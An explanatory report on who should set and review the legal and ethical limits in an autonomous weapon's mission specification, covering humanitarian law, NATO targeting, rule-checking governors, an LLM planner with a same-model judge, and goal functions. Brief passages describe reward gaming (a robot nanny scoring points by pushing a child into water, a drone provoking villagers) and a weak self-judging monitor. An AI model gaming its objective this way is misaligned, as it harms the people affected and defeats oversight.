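# Who Should Set the Legal and Ethical Limits in an Autonomous Military System's Mission, and Who Reviews Them

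## What has to be decided before an autonomous military system is sent on a mission?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and many states are developing more capable ones. On a mission such a system follows a specification: the goals, limits and weights that somebody has written down for it in a form the machine can use. (A weight is a number that fixes how much one aim counts against the others.)

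Much of the specification concerns law and ethics rather than engineering. Its writers must decide what the system may target, how much harm to civilians an attack may cause, and how certain an identification must be before the weapon fires. No treaty establishes who should make or review these decisions.

### Autonomous, remotely controlled and advisory systems

The definition above comes, with small changes, from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared it with the 2012 version and noted that the drafters had dropped "human" from the phrase "human operator". Little turns on this, since the new text defines an operator as a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many scholars use much the same definition, which is why Lundgren and Wood (2026),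 in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view". They also think it too broad for most purposes. It takes in missiles that home on radar signals, missile interceptors and even landmines, and it does not require any artificial intelligence at all. (The American directive excludes mines from its own scope.)

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person looks at the picture, chooses the target and fires, even if that person is on another continent. Software that only advises, for example by ranking possible targets or estimating the damage from a bomb, also falls outside it because a person then decides whether to attack.

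The line between a weapon and advisory software is not firm, though. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a modern network one sensor may find a candidate target, a separate program may confirm it and a third element may fire, and that these parts can swap roles as circumstances change. Sari was writing about a definition that a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. Sari argues that, under a literal reading, equipment that is not a weapon could become part of one merely because it can contribute to a targeting cycle.

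Before the adoption, the group's chair put an interpretation on record, which is preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair distinguished between attacks where the planners have themselves determined the group of targets, such as an enemy formation they have identified, and attacks where they give the system a category and it determines which objects within that category to attack. A system that works from a category stays inside the definition. The distinction matters a good deal for who should set the limits, because an officer who approves an attack on an identified formation has judged those particular vehicles, while whoever defines a category is judging things that nobody has seen yet.

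### Three rules that every specification must respect

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war regardless of the weapon used. Three of its rules are directly relevant to a specification.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects, so a gunner may fire at a tank but not at the civilian bus behind it. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. Destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof would break this rule. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm. If a bridge carries commuters by day and nobody at night, they should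 bomb it at night.

The law does not put a number on "excessive", and what is "feasible" depends on the time and means available. A human crew can make these judgments during the mission, but for an autonomous system, someone has to make them beforehand or instruct the system to stop and request a human decision. Humanitarian law places its obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as ThePrint reported from the UN talks.

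### From the political mandate to the attack

People in a chain of command already make most of the choices in a specification. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes that chain for NATO, drawing on the alliance's doctrine, targeting courses and wargames, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. To illustrate, suppose that a state is firing ballistic missiles at its neighbour from mobile launchers, and NATO is considering sending aircraft to destroy the launchers.

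The North Atlantic Council, on which every member state has a representative, first decides whether to intervene at all. This means judging whether stopping the missiles is worth the deaths a campaign will cause. The Council also sets the military objectives, the end state it wants, and the broad sets of targets the force may consider. Including ballistic missiles in those sets and leaving out power stations is a judgement about how much the war may disrupt civilian life. Ekelhof remarks that this strategic guidance is often "very broad and vague".

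Political and military authorities also issue rules of engagement, which set when and how a force may use violence on an operation. These rules can be stricter than the law. To protect children, for example, a force might be forbidden to fire within 500 metres of a school even where the law would permit it, which sacrifices some military success and perhaps exposes the force's own soldiers to more danger. In a coalition, individual governments add their own restrictions, called caveats. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, writing for the Dutch research organisation TNO, observe that rules of engagement often need further interpretation lower in the chain of command, sometimes under significant time pressure.

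The joint force commander, the officer responsible for carrying out the campaign, turns the goals and rules into a plan. This mostly means setting priorities, deciding whether the launchers matter more than the radars that protect them and how much collateral damage to accept within the limits set from above. Intelligence staff then do most of the work on individual targets (Ekelhof puts their share of all targeting at roughly 85 to 90 percent), and analysing a single enemy system can take them many months. They consider whether each candidate target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if it were left alone. A board that includes legal and political advisers and national representatives discusses the target, and the commander approves it, rejects it or suspends the decision.

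For an approved target, planners choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. The estimate helps the commander judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. By giving final approval, the commander accepts the expected harm in exchange for a particular military gain. The target then passes to a subordinate commander, in this case the one in charge of air forces, who plans the flight and takes precautions, such as choosing the hour, the direction of approach and perhaps a smaller warhead.

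The crew makes the last decisions before the attack. They find the launcher, follow it, and decide in the final seconds whether it is still the target the commander approved and whether a lorry that has just pulled up beside it is a reason to hold fire. Afterwards, other staff assess what the attack achieved and whether it was lawful, and the commander adjusts the plan.

### What moves into the specification

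An autonomous aircraft has no crew to make that last judgement, so somebody has to make it before take-off. Because the launchers move, the system gets an area to search and a description of a launcher instead of a list of coordinates, and the commander approves that description.

The US Department of Defense directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain more input from the operator. Somebody therefore has to decide the area and hours of the mission, which features identify a vehicle as a launcher, how probable an identification must be before the system attacks, how much civilian harm is acceptable to destroy one launcher, and which signs must make the system stop. If the required probability is 90 percent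 instead of 99, the system will destroy more launchers but also hit more lorries by mistake. An engineer can estimate both numbers but cannot determine by measurement how many mistaken strikes are acceptable for each additional launcher destroyed.

Some of these choices will become hard constraints, limits the system may not cross however much doing so would help the mission. Others may become part of a goal function, a formula that scores each possible outcome so that the system can choose the action with the best score.

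People in a chain of command can work with vague instructions. Elands and colleagues observe that commanders translate mission goals into actions in qualitative terms, and that staffs often end up measuring effort, such as the number of sorties flown or munitions dropped, instead of effect. A machine, however, needs the relation between action, effect and goal expressed in numbers. Someone must therefore turn an instruction such as "limit civilian harm" into a figure, and that person is making an ethical decision, whatever their job title.

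Older defensive systems already act on decisions that people made in advance. The Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome can all search for, track and engage incoming missiles automatically. On some aircraft, Ekelhof reports, the crew's only role in releasing countermeasures is to flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. That decision requires little judgement because no one is aboard an incoming missile. Ekelhof excludes such systems from the analysis for a related reason, which is that self-defence involves less planning time, fewer policy constraints and no elaborate targeting process beforehand. Attacking a launcher parked in a village requires all the judgements that the targeting process is meant to provide.

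### The judgements that software carries already

Military planners used software for some of these judgements well before anyone sent an autonomous aircraft to hunt launchers. They estimate collateral damage with a program called DCiDE, and a separate tool calculates how effective a given weapon will be against a given target. The commander uses these uncertain estimates to judge proportionality.

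Elands and colleagues point out that the designers of the algorithms behind such a figure decided which information was important, what to merge into a single value, what to discard as noise and how to measure uncertainty. A program that counts only people inside the blast radius would return a low figure for an attack on a power station at night, even if the station supplied a hospital. Even a conscientious commander who weighed that figure carefully would be considering only what an engineer had chosen to count.

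This contributes to what ethicists call the "many hands problem", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes very hard to say who is responsible for it. Suppose the autonomous aircraft destroys a launcher and kills nine people who were sheltering in a barn next to it. The Council had approved ballistic missiles as a category of target. The commander had approved a description of a launcher and a limit on civilian harm. An analyst had supplied a map that marked the barn as a storage building, and years earlier a designer had assumed that farm buildings are empty at night. Each of them can truthfully say that someone else's decision contributed to the deaths.

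According to Elands and colleagues, the difficulty is that hardly any single person can understand both what each contributor added and how the contributions affected one another. They describe this as a feature of present military practice, with human crews, so autonomy is not the cause. Autonomy does make the problem worse in one respect. It removes the crew, who would have been the last people to look at the barn, so the mission depends more on people who did their work long before.

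### Human control, and by whom

The usual answer to such worries is that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase means that people, not the machine, should in substance decide on the use of force. Beyond that, its meaning is unsettled. Ekelhof found no agreement even on whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or each individual attack. The American directive does not use the phrase and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

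The UN experts' text of September 2026 also requires control and human judgement, but states interpret this differently. Turkey stated for the record that this requirement does not demand constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia holds that each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

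If Turkey's reading is right, people can exercise much of their control before launch, largely through the specification. Ekelhof's account of targeting partly supports this, since it shows people negotiating and exercising control throughout the process, long before anyone releases a weapon. Ekelhof also thinks that autonomous technology could increase control by giving people a better picture of the situation, but that careless use could cause an unacceptable loss of control. Elands and colleagues see one point of agreement among the rival definitions, that intelligent systems should not go beyond boundaries humans have set, but this does not settle which humans should set them.

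International law will not settle the question soon. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed on 21 November 2026 to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. For now, each state has to assign the task under its own constitution and chain of command.

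### Three candidates and three tests

The legislature, the commander and the designer are the three serious candidates for setting the limits. The legislature can claim to speak for the society in whose name the force kills, but it works slowly and far from the battlefield. The commander is the officer who plans or decides on an attack and is legally responsible for the force that carries it out. This officer knows the mission but may have only an hour to prepare it. The designer, meaning the engineers and companies that build the system, including suppliers of its AI models, knows best what the system can and cannot do, but no voter or military authority chose the designer to set the limits. A state can also divide the work, as Elands and colleagues propose, with the legislature setting general terms and the commander setting terms for the mission.

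This report compares the candidates for setting a mission's limits by the standard of legitimacy. A choice of limits is legitimate if it meets three conditions. First, a body with the authority to decide that kind of question for the state must have made it. Second, the limits must be lawful, which means they must at least respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Third, those who made the choice must be accountable, which means others must be able to identify them, demand their reasons and impose consequences. This is a working definition that no treaty or court has laid down.

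A choice of limits can pass one test, such as legality, and fail another, such as authority or record-keeping. A parliament with the authority to act might enact a ceiling on civilian harm that no court would accept as proportionate. An engineer might write limits that satisfy every rule of humanitarian law without having the authority to set them. A commander might have both the authority and the law on their side but keep no record, so that nobody can later reconstruct what the system's instructions were or who approved them. Blaming the system would not solve that last problem. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes a line in the UN draft of March 2026 recognising that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines.

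## How can legal rules be written as constraints that a machine checks?

The most direct way to put law into a specification is to turn each rule into a test that the machine runs before it acts. The test enforces a hard constraint, since the machine does not take any action that fails it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) distinguishes such constraints from ordinary rules, which typically specify which action to take in which context, whereas a constraint specifies what must not happen. Constraints are attractive because, if every action satisfies them, it is mathematically certain that the system will never reach the forbidden state.

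That certainty applies only to the machine's record of the world. Even a flawless constraint against attacking ambulances will not stop a drone from attacking one that its camera software has labelled a van.

Programmers have translated peacetime law into code for decades. In 1986 Sergot and Kowalski expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues recount in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Most of this work concerns matters such as tax calculations and eligibility for benefits, where a register usually holds the relevant facts already, whereas a soldier at a roadblock has no register of who is hostile.

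### From a sentence to a test

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, wrote thirty rules for a simulated military checkpoint, including "Unknown vehicles or persons must be identified before escalation." A soldier would understand this rule at once, but a programmer has to split it into conditions and tie each one to something that a sensor or database can report. The table shows one possible translation for vehicles.

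| Words in the rule | What the machine could check | What the writer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "vehicle" | The camera software labels the object a vehicle | How confident the label must be |
| "unknown" | The number plate matches nothing on the list of expected vehicles | Who keeps the list, and how old it may be |
| "identified" | Two sensors agree on the type of vehicle, and a robot at the gate has checked the occupants' papers | Whether the vehicle, the occupants or both need identifying |
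| "before" | The record of the identification concerns this vehicle and is less than a minute old | How recent the record must be |
| "escalation" | The proposed action is on a list that includes blocking the road and firing | Which actions belong on the list |

The programmer then attaches consequences. If the vehicle is unknown, the action is on the escalation list and no valid identification exists, the machine is prohibited from taking the action. It is permitted to watch the vehicle and tell the driver to stop, because neither action is on the list. If the two sensors identify the vehicle differently, the machine must ask the duty officer.

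Now suppose a lorry with a muddy number plate approaches the west gate at dusk. The plate matches nothing, so the lorry is unknown. Both sensors report a lorry, but the driver ignores the robot's request for papers, so the identification is incomplete. The planning software proposes blocking the road with an unmanned ground vehicle. Because blocking is on the escalation list, the test fails, and the lorry drives through the gate. If the programmer had left blocking off the list, the ground vehicle would have stopped the lorry without breaking the rule.

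Both versions are reasonable readings of the same sentence. The person who wrote the list, rather than the officer who issued the rule, chose between them and so decided how much force the checkpoint may use against a stranger.

Even shortening a rule can change its meaning. Solanki and colleagues' full list includes a rule that forbids the machines to enter restricted zones unless there is a verified threat. In their simplified example of the text given to the planning model, this rule becomes an instruction to protect the zones' access points, so a model given only the short version would not receive the ban on entry.

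### A governor that can refuse to fire

The best-known early design comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype governor that checks lethal actions against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each of its constraints includes a logical formula and some text. If the governor blocks an action, it must notify the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warn the operator about the constraint involved.

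A companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, explains when the weapon may fire. The laws of war supply prohibitions. The rules of engagement for the mission supply obligations, which define the targets that the system must attack and where and when it must do so. The governor then sets a variable called permission-to-fire by a simple test:

*Permission to fire = at least one obligation applies AND no prohibition applies.*

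The system therefore attacks a target only when the law permits the attack and the mission obliges it. If the mission obliges a drone to destroy missile launchers and the drone finds an enemy tank, it does not attack the tank, even if doing so would be lawful. This makes responsibility easier to trace, because every attack follows from an obligation that somebody wrote.

Before the mission, the operator has to read and accept each obligation separately, along with any prohibition that has changed since their training, and then type their name to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues also want to hold responsible the person who writes the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into a form the machine can use. They were right to separate these roles, as the lorry at the west gate shows.

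People can override the governor's decision to fire or its refusal to fire. One operator can immediately stop the weapon from firing. To override a refusal, two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a coded message. The operator must first read and tick off every prohibition that the shot would violate, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that the message to the lawyers would "hopefully" discourage soldiers from attacking illegally. Arkin and colleagues add that it might be wiser not to let people override a refusal at all, so that the system can err only by not firing.

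Taken literally, the published logic for overrides is flawed because it combines the governor's setting and the operator's by "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has set. Suppose the governor permits a shot and the operator overrides it to stop the weapon. A child then walks into view and the governor withdraws its permission. The override is still in place, so it reverses this new setting too, and the weapon can fire. A fielded system would need separate commands for "stop" and "fire".

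In the group's small test of the advisory software, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and set up two missions based on real events. One came from a 2006 Associated Press report of Taliban fighters gathering in a cemetery. The software correctly displayed an obligation to fire on the fighters and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. This is evidence that the software can show an operator the right text, but not that a drone can recognise a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues call their work only a proof of concept.

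### Rules in plain English and a model as judge

Arkin's group wanted constraints written in formal logic and advised against machine learning in the ethical components, except for changes that people could inspect between missions. Solanki and colleagues instead keep the rules in English and have a language model read them.

A user or a sensor sends the system a message, such as "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate." A search program picks the three rules whose wording is most similar to the message. A language model receives those rules, together with the positions and condition of the drones and robots, and writes a plan in a fixed format. A second model, called JudgeLLM, checks whether the plan complies with the rules. After the drones and robots have moved, JudgeLLM checks whether they followed the plan.

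Each of the thirty rules is ranked critical, high or medium. The six critical rules all concern engagement. One forbids lethal or violent force unless sensors have confirmed hostile intent. Another bars operators from overriding the rules of engagement, so this system has no equivalent of Arkin's two coded messages.

However, the search program ignores the ranks and selects rules by the similarity of their words. For the unknown vehicle at the west gate, it selected the inspection procedure, the rule on identification and the rule on restricted zones. It did not select the rule on lethal force, which is ranked critical and is needed when a stranger approaches a military gate. The model never received that rule, so its rank could not affect the plan.

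Solanki and colleagues tested four small, openly available language models in a simulator, giving each the same ten commands. Some commands were routine, such as holding all positions. Others combined two events or conflicted with a rule. For example, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately" conflicts with the rule that at least one machine must stay at every gate. Some models followed this command and left the other gates uncovered.

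The smallest model, Gemma-2B, succeeded on all ten commands and took 4.17 seconds on average. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 6.79 seconds and failed every command in three of the five categories, including the one that tested obedience to the rules. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight commands according to the judge, but on only seven under a strict check of the rules and required actions.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what the best AI could do. The judge is a more lasting problem because it is the same underlying model as the planner with different instructions, although Solanki and colleagues describe it as independent. Two unrelated checks that each miss one violation in ten would both miss only one in a hundred, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the planner may add almost nothing. Blycha and colleagues cite research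 showing that language models recognise their own outputs and score them more favourably than those of other models.

The test also left out the hardest part of a checkpoint guard's job. None of the ten commands required the system to decide whether to shoot, and the simulator included no faulty sensors or enemy trying to deceive it.

### Pairing a mission order with code

Blycha and colleagues propose a different solution, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which separates the legal obligation from the machine's test. The drafter writes the obligation in ordinary language and can attach a deterministic clause, a test that always gives the same answer to the same input. The clause does not have to restate the obligation. In their example, an AI agent that buys cinema tickets must act "as a good agent". The attached clause requires it to call home five times a day for instructions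 and to buy nothing if nobody answers. A computer can check these requirements, though they do not define a good agent.

Before each act, software called the legal interlock applies the clauses. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central server if the answer depends on information not stored on the device. An investigator can later rerun a deterministic clause on the recorded input to confirm the decision.

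For a military mission, the planner drafts an operation order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with clauses. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. An officer's approval puts the plan into force, and the system records that officer as the person who set its scope. (It also records the Accountable Officer whom Australian defence policy requires for every function that uses AI.)

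The worked example is a fictional exercise called Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an autonomous search and rescue drone flies over alpine terrain for "State A". A chip in the drone checks each manoeuvre against four clauses and blocks any that they do not allow, even when mountains have cut the radio link. Once the link returns, the drone sends its records to the central server, which checks them against two more clauses.

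By then the manoeuvre is over. A clause on the server can only reveal a violation afterwards if it happens during the blackout, so any rule that must never be broken has to go on the chip, in a form that the chip can check alone. An order to abandon the mission also cannot reach the drone until the link returns. Until the order arrives, the drone's authority ends only at the limits that the plan fixed in advance, such as the edge of the search area or the end of a time period.

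Blycha and colleagues leave the architecture's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. They accept that judgements of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer. They describe their statements about what the architecture can prevent as design claims that still need a formal specification, and they are awaiting simulation results. Two companies have filed patent applications on the architecture and so have a commercial interest in it.

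AULA helps with legitimacy mainly by providing a better record, which an inquiry could use to find out which officer approved which clause. The inquiry would have more difficulty establishing how much the officer chose, because a drafting tool proposes clauses from a library and human drafters review them. An officer in a hurry may accept whatever the library contains, in which case the people who compiled the library have set the limit.

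### Rules that collide

A system with thirty rules will sometimes be unable to follow all of them. At the simulated checkpoint, one rule requires at least one machine at each gate at all times. Another forbids the system to redeploy all its machines "unless a confirmed threat requires it". If thirty armed men attack the north gate, the second rule seems to allow the system to redeploy every machine, but the first still requires one at each gate. Always applying the first rule would make the exception in the second useless, and the ranking does not settle the conflict because both rules are ranked "high".

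Even when the rules have different ranks, following the higher one can produce a foolish result. A drone with a low battery must return to base or be replaced, but this rule ranks only "medium". If no replacement is available, the higher-ranked rule keeps the drone at its gate until it runs out of power and crashes, leaving the gate unguarded and the force with one fewer drone.

Arkin's governor avoids such puzzles by ranking every prohibition above every obligation, so in the cemetery case the system holds its fire. This order is sensible for an attack that can wait, and it errs in favour of civilians. It is less suitable for a system that defends a field hospital against incoming rockets, because people may die if it does not fire. Whoever sets the order therefore decides whether it is worse to fire wrongly or to hold fire wrongly.

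### Situations that no rule foresaw

The governor also gives some protection against surprises. It lets the drone fire only if an obligation covers the target, and an object that nobody anticipated will usually match no obligation.

This protection fails when a familiar target appears in unfamiliar circumstances. Suppose an enemy crew has abandoned a missile launcher and a family has crawled under it to get out of the rain. The drone has an obligation to destroy launchers in this valley. If no prohibition mentions people under vehicles, and the family is not counted under any general limit on civilian harm, every test gives the same result as for a launcher about to fire.

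Blycha and colleagues concede that their clauses leave unconstrained whatever the drafter omitted. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing an objective will often push the things its designers forgot to mention to extreme values. If a constraint protects schools but none mentions clinics, a system looking for the quickest way to destroy launchers will strike beside a clinic whenever doing so saves even a minute.

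### "Hostile intent" and "feasible"

Some legal terms are hard to write as constraints even for situations that everyone can foresee. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes the principles of distinction and proportionality as fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore difficult to turn into constraints. The terms used alongside them in rules of engagement are no easier to translate.

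The critical checkpoint rule forbids lethal force without confirmed hostile intent, but Solanki and colleagues do not define hostile intent, and no sensor measures it. A programmer would have to substitute signs that sensors can detect, for instance that the vehicle is accelerating towards the gate, that the driver has ignored two warnings and that someone in the cab has a rifle. A program that relied on these signs would classify a farmer with a hunting rifle and failed brakes as hostile, and would miss a suicide bomber who drives up slowly and waves.

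"Feasible" also causes trouble because the same precaution can be feasible in one attack and not in the next. Suppose a second drone could look inside a barn before an attack on a launcher outside. Waiting two minutes for the drone is clearly feasible if the launcher has no fuel, but it may not be if the launcher is about to fire at a city. A programmer could write "wait up to three minutes for a second sensor", which a machine can easily check, but the law will sometimes require a longer wait, and at other times a three-minute delay will put people in the city at too much risk.

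In Blycha and colleagues' architecture, the legal standard stays in ordinary language, and the code only requires or prevents some specific conduct connected with it. The objection that nobody can write "reasonable" as code, they argue, applies only to methods in which the code has to restate the standard.

While the system is operating, the deterministic clause governs. In a later dispute, the ordinary-language version prevails unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This works well for a contract such as a cinema ticket, because a court can order compensation afterwards if the two versions differ. It works much less well for attacks. If a strike satisfies the three-minute clause but a court later finds that a longer wait was feasible, the finding can't undo the harm to the people in the barn.

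A drafter can narrow the gap by making the clause much stricter than the law, for example by forbidding any attack when a person is within 200 metres of the target. Constraints work best when used this way. They will prevent many unlawful attacks but also some lawful ones, and whoever sets the distance decides how many lawful attacks are blocked. If the commander instead wants the system to weigh civilian harm against the value of each target, a fixed limit is not enough and the system needs a goal function.

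### When the machine asks a human

Defenders of rule-based systems reply that critics demand too much. Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, argues that a machine only has to be safe and reliable, with programming that conforms to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and does not need to be ethical. Lucas would require such systems to do at least as well as humans performing similar tasks in similar circumstances, a standard Lucas calls the "Arkin test".

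This standard is fair in one respect, since soldiers at checkpoints also misjudge farmers whose brakes have failed. However, the test requires a set of cases with agreed answers. It is easy to agree afterwards that a lorry was not a missile launcher, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether a precaution was feasible, and then there is no agreed answer to score the machine against.

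The other reply is that the machine can send such questions to a person instead of answering them. AULA does this through its "escalate" verdict. A drafter can also have a human reviewer or a designated AI model check acts that satisfy the clause and refer any that seem inconsistent with the legal standard to a person for a decision. The plan can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for a particular class of attack. This reply is strong when the system has a working communications link and a few minutes to spare. For example, if a drone is watching a parked launcher, a person can judge whether the barn next to it looks inhabited, and little is lost by waiting for the answer.

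The reply weakens as the number of questions grows. If one officer supervises forty drones and each sends three questions an hour, the officer has thirty seconds to answer each question. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that tired reviewers begin to approve requests by reflex. When too many questions arrive, their architecture can narrow what the system may do or require a second approver. It also records the name of everyone who approves an act. This record identifies a careless officer afterwards, but they admit that it does not prevent careless approval.

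When the link is down, the system cannot get an answer and must fall back on a default that someone chose before the mission. The checkpoint rules prescribe defensive monitoring whenever intent is ambiguous. For a drone that hunts launchers, holding fire is usually the safer default for civilians. But if a drone escorting a convoy loses its link as an ambush begins, the same default would have it monitor the attack without firing.

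A machine also refers a decision to a person only if one of its tests detects uncertainty or its instructions require it. In the earlier example, the map wrongly marked a barn as a storage building. If the sensors all identify the vehicle outside as a launcher and no clause reserves the attack for human approval, every test returns "allow" and the system fires without human review.

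## How does a goal function weigh the mission against civilian harm?

A system that has only limits treats every attack within them as equally acceptable. If the limit is two expected civilian deaths, the system may choose an attack that destroys a fuel lorry and kills two civilians over one that destroys a missile launcher and kills nobody. A goal function lets it rank the attack on the launcher higher.

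Elands and colleagues would govern military systems mainly by goal functions, partly because they think only a trade-off can settle a conflict between rules. They want the system to decide as qualified people would with enough time and information. Their introductory example is a self-driving car that balances its passenger's comfort and arrival time against road safety and the environment. Changing the weights may change the car's route.

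The usual form is a weighted sum:

*Score of an outcome = (weight of aim A × amount of A) + (weight of aim B × amount of B) + ...*

A goal function gives harms negative values. The system predicts the possible results of each course of action, estimates how probable each result is, and scores it. It then combines the scores into a single number for each course of action, either by averaging them in proportion to their probability or by using only the worst one. In Elands and colleagues' design, the system explains its choice to the commander, who approves or vetoes it.

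### The car at the gate

The following example and all its numbers are invented. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar setting, an urban base where suicide bombers keep driving at the gate and the commander has installed remotely activated guns.

Guards see a car that they believe carries a bomb. The system can fire at it or raise a barrier. Firing has a 0.9 chance of stopping the car and a 0.2 chance of killing three bystanders. The barrier has a 0.6 chance of stopping it and a 0.1 chance of killing one bystander. If the car gets through, two soldiers die. The goal function adds 10 points for stopping the car and subtracts 10 for each civilian death and 5 for each soldier's death.

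| | Fire | Raise the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the car | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Deduction for civilians | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Expected soldiers' deaths | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Deduction for soldiers | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Average score | 9 − 6 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 |

The system fires. If the deduction for a civilian death were 12, the two options would tie at 0.8, and above 12 the system would raise the barrier.

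The weights may count the two soldiers' lives twice. This happens if saving them is the only reason stopping the car is worth 10 points, since the function also has a separate deduction for soldiers. Removing either entry reverses the result. The barrier wins 5 to 3 without the deduction for soldiers, and −5 to −7 without the points for stopping the car. The original weights make sense only if stopping the car also achieves something else, such as protecting the buildings behind the gate.

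The worst-case rule gives a different answer even at the original weights. The worst result of firing is that the car gets through anyway and three bystanders and two soldiers die, which scores −40. The worst result of raising the barrier is that one bystander and two soldiers die, which scores −20, so the system raises the barrier. The rule ignores probability, even though it looks more humane here. Firing would still score −40 if the chance of hitting a bystander were one in a million. If the designer adds "do nothing" to the options, that option scores −10, because two soldiers are certain to die but no civilian is at risk, so the system chooses it.

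A hard constraint can also rule out an action, whatever the weights are. If the system may not take any action with more than 0.5 expected civilian deaths, it may not fire, because firing would cause an expected 0.6.

This example assumes that the guards are right about the car. If there is a one in five chance that it is harmless, the average score for firing falls to 0.4 and the score for the barrier falls to 0.6, without counting harm to the innocent driver. An engineer can help estimate that chance, but the civilian weight, the choice between the average and the worst case, and the cap are moral and legal decisions. Any one of them can determine whether the system fires.

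### Scoring the action as well as the result

The scores in the example depend only on whether the car is stopped and who dies. Such a function can reward a system for creating the problem it solves. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny that scores 0.5 when a child has been rescued from a lake and −0.2 when the child is in the water. A robot that is sure of its rescue skills gains 0.3 by pushing the child in and pulling it out again. Averaging the scores over the whole sequence does not discourage this, because the average is 0.15 whether the robot makes one rescue or makes two with a push in between. Similarly, a drone that earns points for every threat it removes from a convoy's path might fly low over a village to provoke armed men into showing themselves.

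Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, reject functions of the form U(s'), which score only the resulting state of the world, s'. They propose U(s,a,s'), which also takes into account the starting state s and the action a.

A goal function U(s') that scores only the resulting state misses differences that matter under the law of war. Suppose one drone strikes a missile launcher and a fragment kills a farmer. Another drone shoots the farmer on purpose, so that the launcher's crew runs out to help, and then destroys the launcher. Both missions end with a wrecked launcher and a dead farmer, so U(s') gives them the same score. The first strike may be lawful, but the rule of distinction forbids the second drone's conduct. How the starting state came about also matters. Attacking a village whose people left last week is different from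 attacking one that the system emptied at gunpoint to make the attack permissible.

Kester works at TNO and is one of Elands' co-authors, so the two proposals are related. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) describes the underlying theory. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome alone, while augmented utilitarianism also considers the agent, the action itself and the person judging it. The argument for this is psychological. People condemn an act most strongly when they see someone deliberately harming a vulnerable victim, so a function that leaves out the agent and the action cannot match their judgements.

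Aliman and Kester would build a function for a whole society by first having people agree on a list of measurable factors. Each person would then divide a total weight of 1 among the factors they care about and choose a curve for each, which determines, for example, whether a tenth death counts as much as the first. The society's function is the sum of everyone's scores, and people would revise it at regular intervals, much like holding elections.

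This approach has two weaknesses as a guide for weapons. First, the action affects the total only if someone has listed a factor that describes it, so writing the function as U(s,a,s') does not ensure that deliberate killing counts for more than accidental killing. Second, and more seriously, the people who assign the weights belong to the society that sends the weapon, and the villagers who live next to the launcher do not take part. Aliman and Kester describe their theory as non-normative, meaning that it works out what a society should want from that society's own aims and does not prescribe those aims. A society that cared nothing for enemy civilians would therefore get a function that gave them no weight. Heijnen and colleagues at least list citizens in a mission area among the groups they would like to learn how to involve.

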